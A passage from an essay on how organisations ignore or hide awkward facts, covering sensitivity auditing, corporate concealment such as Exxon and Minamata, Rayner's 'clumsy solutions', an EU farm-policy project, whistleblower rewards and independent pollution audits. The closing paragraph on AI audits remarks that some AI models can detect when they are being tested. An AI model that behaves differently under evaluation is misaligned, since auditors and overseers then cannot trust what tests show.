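| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Nobody had varied all the doubtful choices at once, which might show that a country's rank could be anywhere from 5 to 20 |

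A minister who read this audit before reforming her schools would learn that a fall of three places might mean nothing, though a full analysis might show that the ranking is fairly stable. The audit cannot show why the OECD had not done that analysis. The organisers have a motive to avoid it, because a table that puts a country somewhere between fifth and twentieth would get less attention from newspapers, but thorough testing is also expensive.

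An audit can miss the most important error if the auditors accept the modellers' idea of what is uncertain. *Sensitivity auditing* (Saltelli 2011), a set of seminar slides, gives the example of Yucca Mountain, the proposed American store for nuclear waste. Its safety model contained 286 smaller models. The modellers let the speed of water through the rock vary between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Then other researchers reported traces of chlorine-36, a product of nuclear bomb tests, deep in the mountain, which suggested that some water had travelled down within decades. Later measurements disagreed about this. But if the true figure was about 3,000 millimetres a year, as Saltelli supposes, testing values between 0.02 and 1 could not have revealed the danger. Such testing also can't show how much the inputs that modellers hold fixed matter.

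The economist Edward Leamer proposed a standard that can help detect constructed ignorance. He would trust a conclusion only if it had been tested under a range of assumptions wide enough to be credible, and the resulting range of answers was narrow enough to be useful. Many published conclusions would fail this standard. Leamer suggested that few economists apply such methods because "their honesty seems destructive".

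Companies can exploit the same tool. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that someone can exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment, much as the tobacco industry did. In 2006 the White House budget office proposed that agencies include a sensitivity analysis in influential risk assessments. Saltelli quotes a critic who said the aim was to "bog the process down, in the name of transparency". An auditor should therefore ask whether a wider range of inputs reflects real evidence or was chosen only to make the answer look unknowable.

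### Comparing private and public statements

Supran and colleagues compared Exxon's internal forecasts with its public statements. Unlike sensitivity auditing, this method can show that an organisation had knowledge it did not share. But the comparison usually comes too late, because outsiders get internal documents through leaks, lawsuits or archives.

A factory owned by the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into the bay at Minamata, Japan, and poisoned people who ate the fish. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956, but Chisso kept using the process responsible until 1968. The European Environment Agency reports that the company knew it was discharging methylmercury and hindered research into the cause. In 1959 the head of the company's hospital produced the disease in a cat by feeding it factory waste. He testified about this in 1970, after the victims had fallen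 ill, and his testimony helped them in court.

Sometimes the public record is enough to raise suspicion. The American beryllium industry hired public relations firms to dispute evidence that workers were developing lung disease at legal levels of exposure. When it could no longer credibly deny this, it gave a new reason for delaying a stricter limit. Anyone following the debate could have noticed that the industry, like Karolinska's managers, had changed its reasons, and asked to see its internal data.

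Before approving a project, a regulator or lender can ask for the internal forecasts behind the public promise, with their dates and authors. If the firm's planners expect to finish in June but its brochure promises March, it can see the difference before anyone loses money. As with Exxon, the difference doesn't show what the people in charge believe.

The comparison also depends on somebody having written the awkward fact in a document that the regulator receives. The booking firm's monthly report contained no hint of a delay, so a regulator who compared it with the promise to the customer would have found nothing wrong. To learn about June, she would have had to ask the programmers.

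## Whether constructed ignorance can be corrected

The regulator would learn about June by asking the programmers, but the booking firm's board would still decide without them. Rayner wanted decisions to include people who know the awkward facts and have their own reasons for raising them, an arrangement he called clumsy.

The law professor Michael Shapiro coined the term "clumsy institution" in 1988, in work on how the United States chooses judges. Some states let voters elect judges, which makes them answerable to the public. In others, a commission draws up a list and the governor picks from it, which favours legal skill. Federal judges serve for life, which protects their independence. As Thompson and Verweij explain in *The Case for Clumsiness* (2004), Shapiro wanted to escape the idea that people who face contradictory definitions of a problem must choose one and reject the rest. Applied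 to judges, that idea would mean choosing one of these principles and designing the whole system around it.

### Four outlooks

Rayner and his colleagues combined Shapiro's idea with cultural theory, which Mary Douglas began and Rayner helped develop. The theory classifies social settings on two scales. "Grid" measures how far fixed roles, such as rank or sex, limit what people may do. "Group" measures how far belonging to a social unit governs their lives. Monks, who give up their property and depend on the monastery for everything, are very high on group. A trader who chooses his own partners is low on both. Each combination of high and low goes with its own view of nature, and so of climate change.

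| Outlook | Grid | Group | How people see nature | What they want done about climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | High | High | Stable within limits that experts can discover | Treaties, planning and regulation |
| **Individualist** | Low | Low | Robust and quick to recover | Innovation and free markets |
| **Egalitarian** | Low | High | Fragile, with everything connected | Simpler lives and drastic cuts by rich countries |
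| **Fatalist** | High | Low | Without rhyme or reason | Nothing, since it would make no difference |

Thompson and Verweij argue that each outlook contains some wisdom the others miss, and that each fails on its own. Hierarchies without critics become corrupt and narrow-minded, markets need somebody to enforce contracts, and egalitarian groups have no good way to settle quarrels. Their argument is useful for Rayner's purposes because people with one outlook often enjoy raising facts that people with another would rather not hear. For example, a taxpayers' association will publicize the railway cost overruns that a transport ministry does not advertise.

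Verweij, Douglas and colleagues, including Rayner, therefore called for policies that combine all the opposing perspectives in *Clumsy solutions for a complex world* (2006). In his 2012 article, Rayner cites their requirement that "all the voices are heard and responded to". The Danish hospital planners' consultations showed that hearing people is easier than responding to them.

### The Kyoto treaty as a test

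Thompson and Verweij apply the theory to climate change. They describe the Kyoto treaty as a hierarchical solution, in which governments take expert advice, agree on binding limits and impose them on everyone else. They think the treaty was doomed because it did nothing to make cutting emissions cheaper or even profitable, the approach an individualist would have tried first.

They wrote in June 2004 that the treaty had "finally collapsed" in December 2003 because Russia would not ratify it. Russia ratified it in November 2004, and it took effect in February 2005. Their mistake was serious because they had used the collapse as evidence that policies built on one outlook fail.

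Verweij (2022), in *Clumsy solutions and climate change*, finds that all seven predictions he derives from the theory have held up. He helped build the theory, so his assessment is not independent. The predictions include the fate of the Kyoto Protocol and whether renewable energy could become competitive with help from national governments. The record on renewable energy is impressive. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, partly because Germany and other countries guaranteed a price for solar power. Environmentalists liked the German scheme because it replaced coal and nuclear power, while farmers and investors liked the steady income. Verweij's prediction about how effective a non-binding global treaty would be is more doubtful, since the world will probably exceed the main limit in the Paris Agreement.

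It is too easy to recognise a clumsy solution afterwards, because almost any policy that lasts has several kinds of supporters. A fairer test would have people score how many outlooks each policy included without knowing how it turned out, and then compare the scores with the results. In *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, Ney and Verweij (2015) sorted 17 widely used ways of making decisions, and judged six most likely to start the right kind of dialogue, seven least likely and four nearly good enough. They based these judgements on theory, so they are predictions rather than observed results.

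### Who still goes unheard

On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers heard Thiokol's engineers and responded by reversing the burden of proof, asking them to prove that the launch would be unsafe. Verweij and colleagues' requirement therefore needs a standard for what counts as a response. At the least, people responding to a conclusion they dislike should ask for no more evidence than they would for one they liked.

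Clumsiness also helps least with people who have stopped speaking up. Thompson and Verweij find only three stories about climate change because a fatalist with a voice would no longer be a fatalist. Yet fatalists, who are in fixed roles with no group behind them, often know the awkward facts, so somebody has to ask them. The booking firm's programmers complain to each other over lunch, and some people who received a Robodebt demand probably paid because arguing seemed pointless.

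A variety of outlooks does not guarantee that anyone has the necessary facts either. A cabinet with a hierarchist, an individualist and an egalitarian in it could still have approved Robodebt if none of them had seen the legal advice against it.

Rayner knew that his remedy would be unpopular. In notes for a 2006 lecture, which the blog post *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013) reproduces, he calls it "a hard sell" for a policymaker to announce that she is waiting for a clumsy solution to emerge, because voters expect her to fix the problem. He adds that policymakers demand a scientific bottom line, although they rarely use it to make policy.

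### Agreements that depend on silence

Rayner's own account raises a more serious difficulty. He writes in *Uncomfortable knowledge* that clumsy settlements can be left implicit, and that some may depend on this, because they let people get along without questioning each other's motives and worldviews too deeply. But he also counts hidden disagreement among the things that uncomfortable knowledge may reveal. Clumsy settlements are supposed to admit uncomfortable knowledge, yet some may survive only by keeping part of it out. For example, a consultant who asks the parties on a city council what they mean by a "sustainable" transport plan exposes ignorance, as Rayner recommends, but may destroy the kind of settlement he offers as a remedy.

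The problem is partly that Rayner groups different kinds of agreement together. One is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement", in which judges, for example, agree on a verdict but not on the principle behind it. Another is "constructive ambiguity", which Rayner illustrates with sustainable development. The first is easier to defend because it leaves only people's reasons unstated, while the second leaves unclear what they have agreed to do. If the council agrees to build a tramline because one party wants cleaner air and the other wants more shoppers, neither loses much by learning the other's motive. If the parties have agreed only on the word "sustainable", they still have to decide what to build before construction can start.

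Parties that support a project for different reasons also find different facts relevant. Suppose a forecast shows that the tram will attract shoppers but leave the air no cleaner. The party that wants shoppers then has a motive to withhold the forecast from the party that wants cleaner air. The council could let its members keep their motives private but give every forecast to all of them. The agreement might collapse, but the party that wants cleaner air had joined it only because it was misinformed.

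People can leave a disagreement unspoken without being ignorant of it. Negotiators of the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland left it unclear whether the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to disarm before its political allies could join the government. The parties knew that they read the text differently. The ambiguity got the agreement signed, and disputes over it then led to suspensions of the new government, but the IRA gave up its weapons in 2005. This case is the best defence of implicit settlements. The defence holds only if everyone whose decision depends on the disagreement knows about it, even if nobody mentions it in public.

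### More views of the problem

In their last essay, Rayner and Sarewitz ask for institutions that make "cognitive pluralism explicit". They do not say how to reconcile this with Rayner's earlier remark about leaving settlements implicit.

Rayner and Sarewitz are writing about disputes in which facts are uncertain, values conflict, stakes are high and decisions are urgent, which the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz called post-normal. More research rarely ends such disputes. The ecologist C. S. Holling found that foresters managed insects and wildfires differently because they made different assumptions about how nature works. Rayner and Sarewitz doubt that another 1,000 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide would win over a conservative who opposes global governance.

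One of Rayner and Sarewitz's examples is a 1989 Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. The federal government had spent years in court over whether it had enough evidence of harm to restrict particular chemicals. Massachusetts instead helped companies find substitutes that did the same job, so environmentalists and manufacturers could both support the work without agreeing on the risk. Between 1990 and 2005, companies covered by the law cut their use of toxic chemicals by 40 per cent and their on-site releases by 91 per cent. Rayner and Sarewitz give no figures for similar companies in other states, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

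Rayner and Sarewitz's case of natural gas shows that people can agree on an estimate without knowing whether it is accurate. In 1988 the US Geological Survey estimated that the country had 254 trillion cubic feet of recoverable gas, while the gas industry estimated 400 trillion. The agency then brought industry and university experts into a process that government scientists had run alone. The enlarged group changed the assumptions and definitions, and by 1995 the official estimate was 1,075 trillion. Rayner and Sarewitz say the new figure was more scientifically sound only in that nobody contested it any longer, and that its accuracy was "still unknowable".

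People can learn more than that suggests. American producers have extracted more than 600 trillion cubic feet of gas since 1995, so the industry was probably right that the old estimate was too low, although the estimates did not all count the same kinds of gas. But the industry wanted a high estimate, and a group with so many industry experts might also have agreed on one that was far too high.

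Rayner and Sarewitz also praise the US Federal Reserve, whose members consult economic models, argue, and then usually change interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point or not at all. Small steps let them learn from mistakes. But debate did not protect them from the mortgage crisis. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, one of the governors, suggested to the chairman, Alan Greenspan, that examiners look into abusive mortgage lending by bank subsidiaries. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board, so the board had no chance to debate it.

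The obvious objection to pluralism is that it lets in unfounded claims. A tobacco company could argue that it too has a view of the problem and should have a say in the decision. Rayner and Sarewitz partly answer this objection by limiting their argument to post-normal disputes. They count vaccines and surgery as reliable knowledge, since people can see for themselves whether they work. But a company that manufactures doubt is trying to make settled facts look uncertain, and if it succeeds, it moves the dispute into the post-normal category, where its view counts.

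Some writers claim that climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has "no knowable relationship to 'reality'". Scientists can't observe it directly, but they can compare forecasts that rely on it with later temperatures. Most of the forecasts by Exxon's scientists turned out to be fairly accurate.

A better answer is to let many views in and then try to eliminate some. Saltelli and Giampietro propose quantitative story-telling, in which analysts try to refute each competing account of a problem by asking whether it is feasible, viable and desirable. A plan is not feasible if it needs more farmland than exists. It is not viable if the economy could not sustain it, for example because it needs more farm workers than the country can pay. Calculation cannot settle whether a plan is desirable, because that depends on the values of the people it affects.

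### Quantitative story-telling in Brussels

The European Union funded a large trial of this method in the MAGIC project, which ran from 2016 to 2020 and examined policies on water, energy and food. In *The technique is never neutral*, Saltelli, Benini and colleagues say the project checked policymakers' stories about why a policy is needed, what it should do and how it will work. They report finding "a lot" of uncomfortable knowledge.

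Blackstock, Waylen and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing post-normal science with or for EU policy actors*, describe how they tried the method on farm policy. The procedure had five steps:

1. Identify a story that matters to officials, using documents and interviews.
2. Decide what to measure.
3. Collect figures on the flows of money, materials, energy and labour through the system.
4. Choose which results to present, and put them in context.
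5. Discuss with officials what the results mean.

They went through the steps twice, in 2017–18 and 2019–20. The first story was that EU farm policy's aims of making farmers competitive and protecting the environment conflict. The second was that the policy claims to support sustainable farming while farming's side effects harm sustainability inside and outside Europe.

The researchers gave Commission staff much unwelcome news. The EU was unlikely to meet the United Nations goal on hunger, nutrition and sustainable agriculture on its current course. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the official summary of the project's last phase, adds that Europe depends heavily on resources from abroad and that its demand for livestock feed may damage the environment elsewhere. The project also concluded that technical solutions such as biofuels, electric cars and new sources of water would not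 be enough to meet the Paris Agreement's targets at any feasible scale.

Some results were easy to grasp once the researchers showed emissions per hectare alongside total emissions. Suppose farms in one country emit 10 tonnes of greenhouse gas per hectare on 1 million hectares, while farms in another emit 2 tonnes per hectare on 10 million. Officials who look only at emissions per hectare will worry about the first country, although the second emits twice as much in total. Several participants suddenly saw that a similar focus on intensive farming in places like the Netherlands had drawn attention away from total emissions in places like France.

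The discussions mostly disappointed the researchers, though. They held a workshop with six agriculture officials in 2018, then three more sessions with 15, 12 and 8 participants from EU bodies and other organisations. They usually had 90 minutes to explain an unfamiliar method and discuss its implications. When the researchers asked which political and bureaucratic arrangements were blocking change, participants talked about technical details instead. Some officials resisted the suggestion that European farming was unsustainable, and others said the Commission was already solving the problem. Members of the European Parliament and campaigning organisations were more receptive. Blackstock notes in her slides about the project, *Uncomfortable Knowledge in WEF Nexus Governance*, that participants had expected technical solutions while the researchers had expected a debate.

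Blackstock and colleagues are cautious about calling the technical questions diversion and the claim of progress dismissal. When officials asked them to study organic farming, they took this as an attempt to avoid the larger problems. With hindsight, they think the officials may have wanted evidence for a more ambitious environmental policy. The researchers could not tell diversion from a useful request at the time, even though they were in the room and looking for uncomfortable knowledge, and an outsider would find it even harder.

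The officials also had some reason to question the method. In 2019–20 the researchers had not asked them to choose the story, which already stated that farming was harming sustainability. This made the procedure less plural than the one Saltelli and Giampietro proposed. Official European reports had reached similar conclusions about the UN goal, so the EU was not hiding them, and the Commission had paid for the project.

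A simpler explanation for the response is that nobody in the room was responsible for the whole problem. Blackstock and colleagues found that everyone was interested in the UN goals but few people were responsible for them. An official who manages one subsidy can do little with a finding about the entire food system. The researchers believe their results, along with many others, helped change some of the Commission's thinking, such as its decision to expand its database of farm accounts to cover sustainability. Nobody can say how much MAGIC contributed, and CORDIS concedes that a single project can't change European institutions.

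### Rules that do not rely on goodwill

MAGIC depended on busy officials choosing to attend an uncomfortable seminar. Lawmakers can instead protect people who disclose awkward facts, or require companies to produce those facts.

| Remedy | What it mainly blocks | How it can become a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidential incident reports** | Denial, because the warning leaves a record outside the chain of command | Officials treat collecting reports as their response to the danger |
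| **Protected or rewarded whistleblowing** | Denial, and dismissal by the boss whom the warning embarrasses | Managers investigate who spoke instead of what she said |
| **A duty to test before sale** | Dismissal on the ground that there is no evidence of harm | Companies and regulators argue over files while the product stays on sale |
| **Independent investigators** | Denial and dismissal, because they can demand records and publish their findings | Ministers say they can't act until the report arrives |
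| **Outside audits** | Displacement, if auditors check the indicator against the real problem | Managers work on passing the audit |

Confidential reporting in aviation began with an unknown known. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA runs the system and removes their names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

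The system has received about two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and cockpit warnings have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. Voluntary reports also can't show how often a problem happens. NASA tried to find out by surveying thousands of pilots, then in 2007 refused to give the results to the Associated Press, partly because they might damage public confidence in the airlines. It released some of the results after members of Congress protested.

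Having the information is not enough either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close there 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 cases they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had access to the data. A rule requiring the agency to respond publicly once near misses passed a set number might have forced somebody to look at them.

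There is better evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere. In health care they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. Hospitals and drug companies also differ from other firms in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The reward probably has to be large, because 82 per cent of the named employees said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

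However, these rewards apply only to breaches of the law. The booking programmers would get nothing for revealing a late delivery, and Thiokol's engineers were not reporting a crime. A hotline also does not stop managers from turning on the person who uses it. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. British regulators fined him £642,430.

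The EU's 2006 chemicals law counters the incentive not to test by making sellers responsible for safety data. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must normally register it and supply that data, with more tests for larger quantities. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, but the data is often inadequate. In 2018 Germany's risk assessment institute found that about a third of the files it examined on the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements, yet the chemicals were on sale. If officials treat completed registrations as a measure of safety, the rule has led to displacement. Massachusetts avoided this problem by looking for substitutes before anyone had established how risky a chemical was, but that works only where a safer substitute exists.

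Independent investigators can find out what people knew. America's National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the transport department since 1975. People suing for damages may not use its reports as evidence, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions. But the board usually investigates after a disaster, and it can only recommend changes. It called for automatic train control after a collision in 1969. Congress made such a system compulsory on many lines in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

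The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state regulator and 473 factories. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

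According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that the AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and its results are not yet known. The companies are supposed to hire their auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. If each company chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

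An auditor with enough access could still find things that a company has missed, as METR did at OpenAI. The value of such audits will depend largely on whether auditors can choose what to examine, publish without the company's permission and have their work checked by somebody else. A factory manager can turn down the furnaces for a pollution auditor's visit, but some AI models can detect a test themselves, so AI auditors would need to examine records of ordinary use as well as test results.
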